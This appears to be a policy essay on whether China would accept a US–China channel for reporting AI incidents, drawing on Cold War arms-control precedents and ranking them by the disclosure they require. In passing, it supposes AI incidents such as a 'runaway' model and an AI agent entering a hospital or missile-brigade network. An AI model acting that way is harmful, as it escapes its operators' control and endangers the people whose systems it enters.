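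A Chinese defense spokesman said that China's advance notice of a submarine missile test demonstrated the "openness and transparency" of its armed forces (Global Times, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026). Washington wanted a "regularized notification arrangement" (Khaliq and Gokce, *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean*, 2026). China considers such notice a courtesy, so it decides when to give it and what to include. The United States wants a rule that would bind China even when relations are poor.

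Even a late and incomplete notice is useful, because it tells the recipient's officers that a launch is coming and lets them check the missile's path against the declared landing area. But notices that depend on goodwill are unreliable. An unannounced launch might be an attack or just a lapse in courtesy, whereas it would be a serious warning if China notified every test.

China's record on chemical weapons is the best evidence that it can accept much more than notices. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the white paper, which says that no other member has received more. That partly reflects the size of the Chinese chemical industry, but China still let foreign inspectors into private and state-run factories hundreds of times. China probably found the convention easier to accept because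 it applies the same rules to every member, an international body sends the inspectors, and chemical plants have nothing to do with China's ability to retaliate.

Some Chinese scholars also treat US–Soviet practice as a guide. In his earlier essay on the Cold War negotiations, Wu drew lessons for Beijing about regular dialogue and greater openness in military modernization. Zhou Bo, the retired colonel, wants the US and Chinese militaries to copy the habits of American and Soviet officers. These scholars don't make policy, and Wu's criticism of the Chinese tradition implies that it still prevails. But Chinese officials read their work, and the Soviet Union had its own doubters who later changed their minds.

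China is not always the reluctant side. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Beijing revealed that the two militaries were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Defense officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. The memorandum was still unfinished in early December, and the South China Morning Post blamed differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

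### Whether the reluctance extends to AI

This history can be read in at least three ways for the AI channel. The pessimistic reading is that Beijing will treat AI incidents the way it treats missiles. China is again the weaker side, behind by roughly four to nine months, and a notice about a runaway Chinese model could show a stronger rival what Chinese laboratories can do and where their controls fail. The September text fits this reading, because a government may choose whether to use a "channel", and China's version contains no duty to report. Beijing could send a message when it suited its interests and describe that as openness. China has also left crisis calls unanswered, which supports this reading.

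Chinese secrecy might matter even more when China is the victim of an intrusion. The draft rules would have Beijing report suspicious intrusions into its critical networks, and Washington would learn from the reports which intrusions China can detect and, from what they omit, which it can't. In the earlier example, reporting made sense if the chance of a misreading was above 10%, because a short notice did 10 units of harm and a misread break-in did 100. If Beijing counts another 30 units for exposing a weakness to a stronger rival, the threshold rises to 40%.

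A more hopeful reading is that China's objections to nuclear transparency don't apply to AI, because nobody is asking China to reveal an arsenal. Reporting that a commercial agent had entered an American hospital's network would not reveal whether Chinese missiles could survive an attack. Most Chinese models are open, so a report on one would also reveal fewer secrets about the model itself. The chemical inspections show that China will open its civilian industry when it thinks the rules are fair. September brought more direct evidence, when China promised the United States a channel for AI incidents after years of refusing a regular arrangement for missile launches.

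Most of that evidence concerns civilian systems. An American AI agent in the network of a Chinese missile brigade would involve both kinds of secrecy, because Beijing would have to discuss its nuclear command network to complain about it. The hopeful reading therefore probably applies to companies' mistakes but not to the incidents most likely to start a war.

It is also possible that AI talks serve as a substitute for nuclear ones, since they would let both leaders announce progress on a frightening subject while Beijing keeps its arsenal out of negotiations. The order of events fits this explanation. Four months after China suspended the nuclear consultations, Xi and Biden agreed on the sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, which did not mention numbers of weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account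 of their bilateral meeting in Shenzhen, covers AI safety but not nuclear weapons.

The order of events fits other explanations just as well. Beijing may have accepted the sentence in 2024 because it required no concessions, and AI may be on the agenda because both governments worry about it. The strongest evidence against substitution is that China also agreed to a nuclear dialogue on the same day in Shenzhen. There is also no sign that Beijing has ever offered more on AI in return for less pressure over its warheads. When Trump raised denuclearization in October, Chinese officials repeated their old condition. Substitution seems the weakest of these explanations, though it would gain support if the AI talks produced results in 2027 and the nuclear dialogue never met.

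Beijing's response to a US arms sale to Taiwan could show whether its reluctance about nuclear talks extends to AI. In May Trump was holding back a decision on a $14 billion arms package for the island, according to Semafor's *The US and China's delicate, new equilibrium*. If he approves it and Beijing suspends the AI dialogue along with the nuclear one, as it suspended the consultations in 2024, its reluctance has carried over. If Beijing walks out of the nuclear talks but keeps answering messages about AI, it regards AI as a separate matter. If Trump keeps delaying the package, the question would remain unanswered, though the delay might also keep the channel open.

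### The "strategic stability" action plan

According to the Chinese account, Xi and Trump also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". An American arms control specialist could easily take this for a nuclear plan, because in that field strategic stability means a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first or by racing to build more weapons.

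The Chinese phrase, "constructive relationship of strategic stability", covers far more. The White House accepted it after the Beijing summit in May and added that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". Bishop (2026), in *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability*, traces it to Xi's long effort to get Washington to accept a "new type" of relationship between great powers. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability, and He Weiwen, of a Beijing think tank, links it to trade. Semafor's columnist reads the phrase as both reassurance and warning, since Beijing offers good relations if Washington respects its red lines.

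Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what the plan will contain or when it will appear. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that the announcement came from Beijing, not from a joint text. The announcement is therefore poor evidence of China's attitude to AI, though its breadth matters for the channel.

A plan that lists the AI channel would let Chinese officials cite the leaders' agreement when colleagues asked why they were talking to Americans. But if the plan makes AI one item in a relationship that also depends on Taiwan and trade, it gives Beijing a ready reason to close the channel when it is angry about something else. American negotiators could ask for a sentence that keeps the channel open regardless of the other items, but Beijing might well refuse, since this would contradict its policy of linking security talks to the wider relationship. The negotiators could then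 cite Xi's call at the three-way summit for open channels and for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, which he made because mistrust could turn minor friction into a major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

### The Cold War mechanisms ranked by disclosure

The table ranks the eight Cold War agreements by how much each would require Beijing to disclose, from least to most, with the two declaratory agreements tied for first. The ranking is a judgment. The last column lists China's nearest existing practice.

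| Rank | Agreement | What Beijing would have to disclose | Nearest Chinese practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic Principles, 1972, and Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Its intentions | The no-first-use pledge and the 2024 sentence on human control |
| 2 | Hotline, 1963 | Whatever its leader decides to say | The presidents' telephone link since 1998 |
| 3 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Almost nothing beyond what crews can already see | The 2014 code and memorandum on encounters |
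| 4 | Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | That it has noticed interference with its networks, or caused some | None with the United States |
| 5 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Times and places of planned launches, routinely | The agreement with Russia, and voluntary notices of Pacific tests |
| 6 | Accidents Measures, 1971 | Its own failures, and objects its warning systems can't identify | The 1986 convention on reactor accidents |
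| 7 | Standing Consultative Commission, 1972 | Answers to questions about particular suspicious acts | Maritime safety talks since 1998, on a much narrower subject |

China has a better record with Washington on the measures near the top of the table, where it has made pledges, set up telephone links and accepted rules of conduct. The promised AI channel belongs near the bottom, beside the 1971 agreement, because a useful message about an AI incident usually means admitting that something went wrong. Beijing has rarely sent Washington messages of that kind, and it agreed to them in September in a single phrase, so negotiators should not assume that agreement on the details is close.

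Beijing weighs other factors besides disclosure. China resists strengthening the rules for encounters at sea, even though they require little openness, because it objects to the patrols. It accepts chemical inspections, which require a great deal of openness. A mechanism's place in the table therefore shows only how strongly China would object on grounds of secrecy.

The order can also change for AI agreements. A standing commission is last because the Soviet and American commissioners had to explain their own silos and radars. An AI commission that began with public cases, most of them involving American companies, would require very little of Beijing at first and could move up to third or fourth. An AI version of the launch notice might move down, because it could reveal more than a missile notice does. Satellites can see a missile test anyway, but a notice that Chinese AI agents were about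 to be tested on the open internet could reveal a capability that nobody outside the laboratory knew about.

The 1986 reactor convention is a promising precedent for incident notices. China and many other countries already belong to it, and the white paper repeatedly favors rules written through the United Nations over terms set by a few powers. Beijing might therefore find it easier to accept a duty to report AI incidents if dozens of countries had the same duty. Negotiations among dozens of governments usually take longer than talks between two, though the reactor convention was adopted only five months after Chernobyl. More countries would also learn about each Chinese failure, unless the rule limited notices to those the incident could affect.
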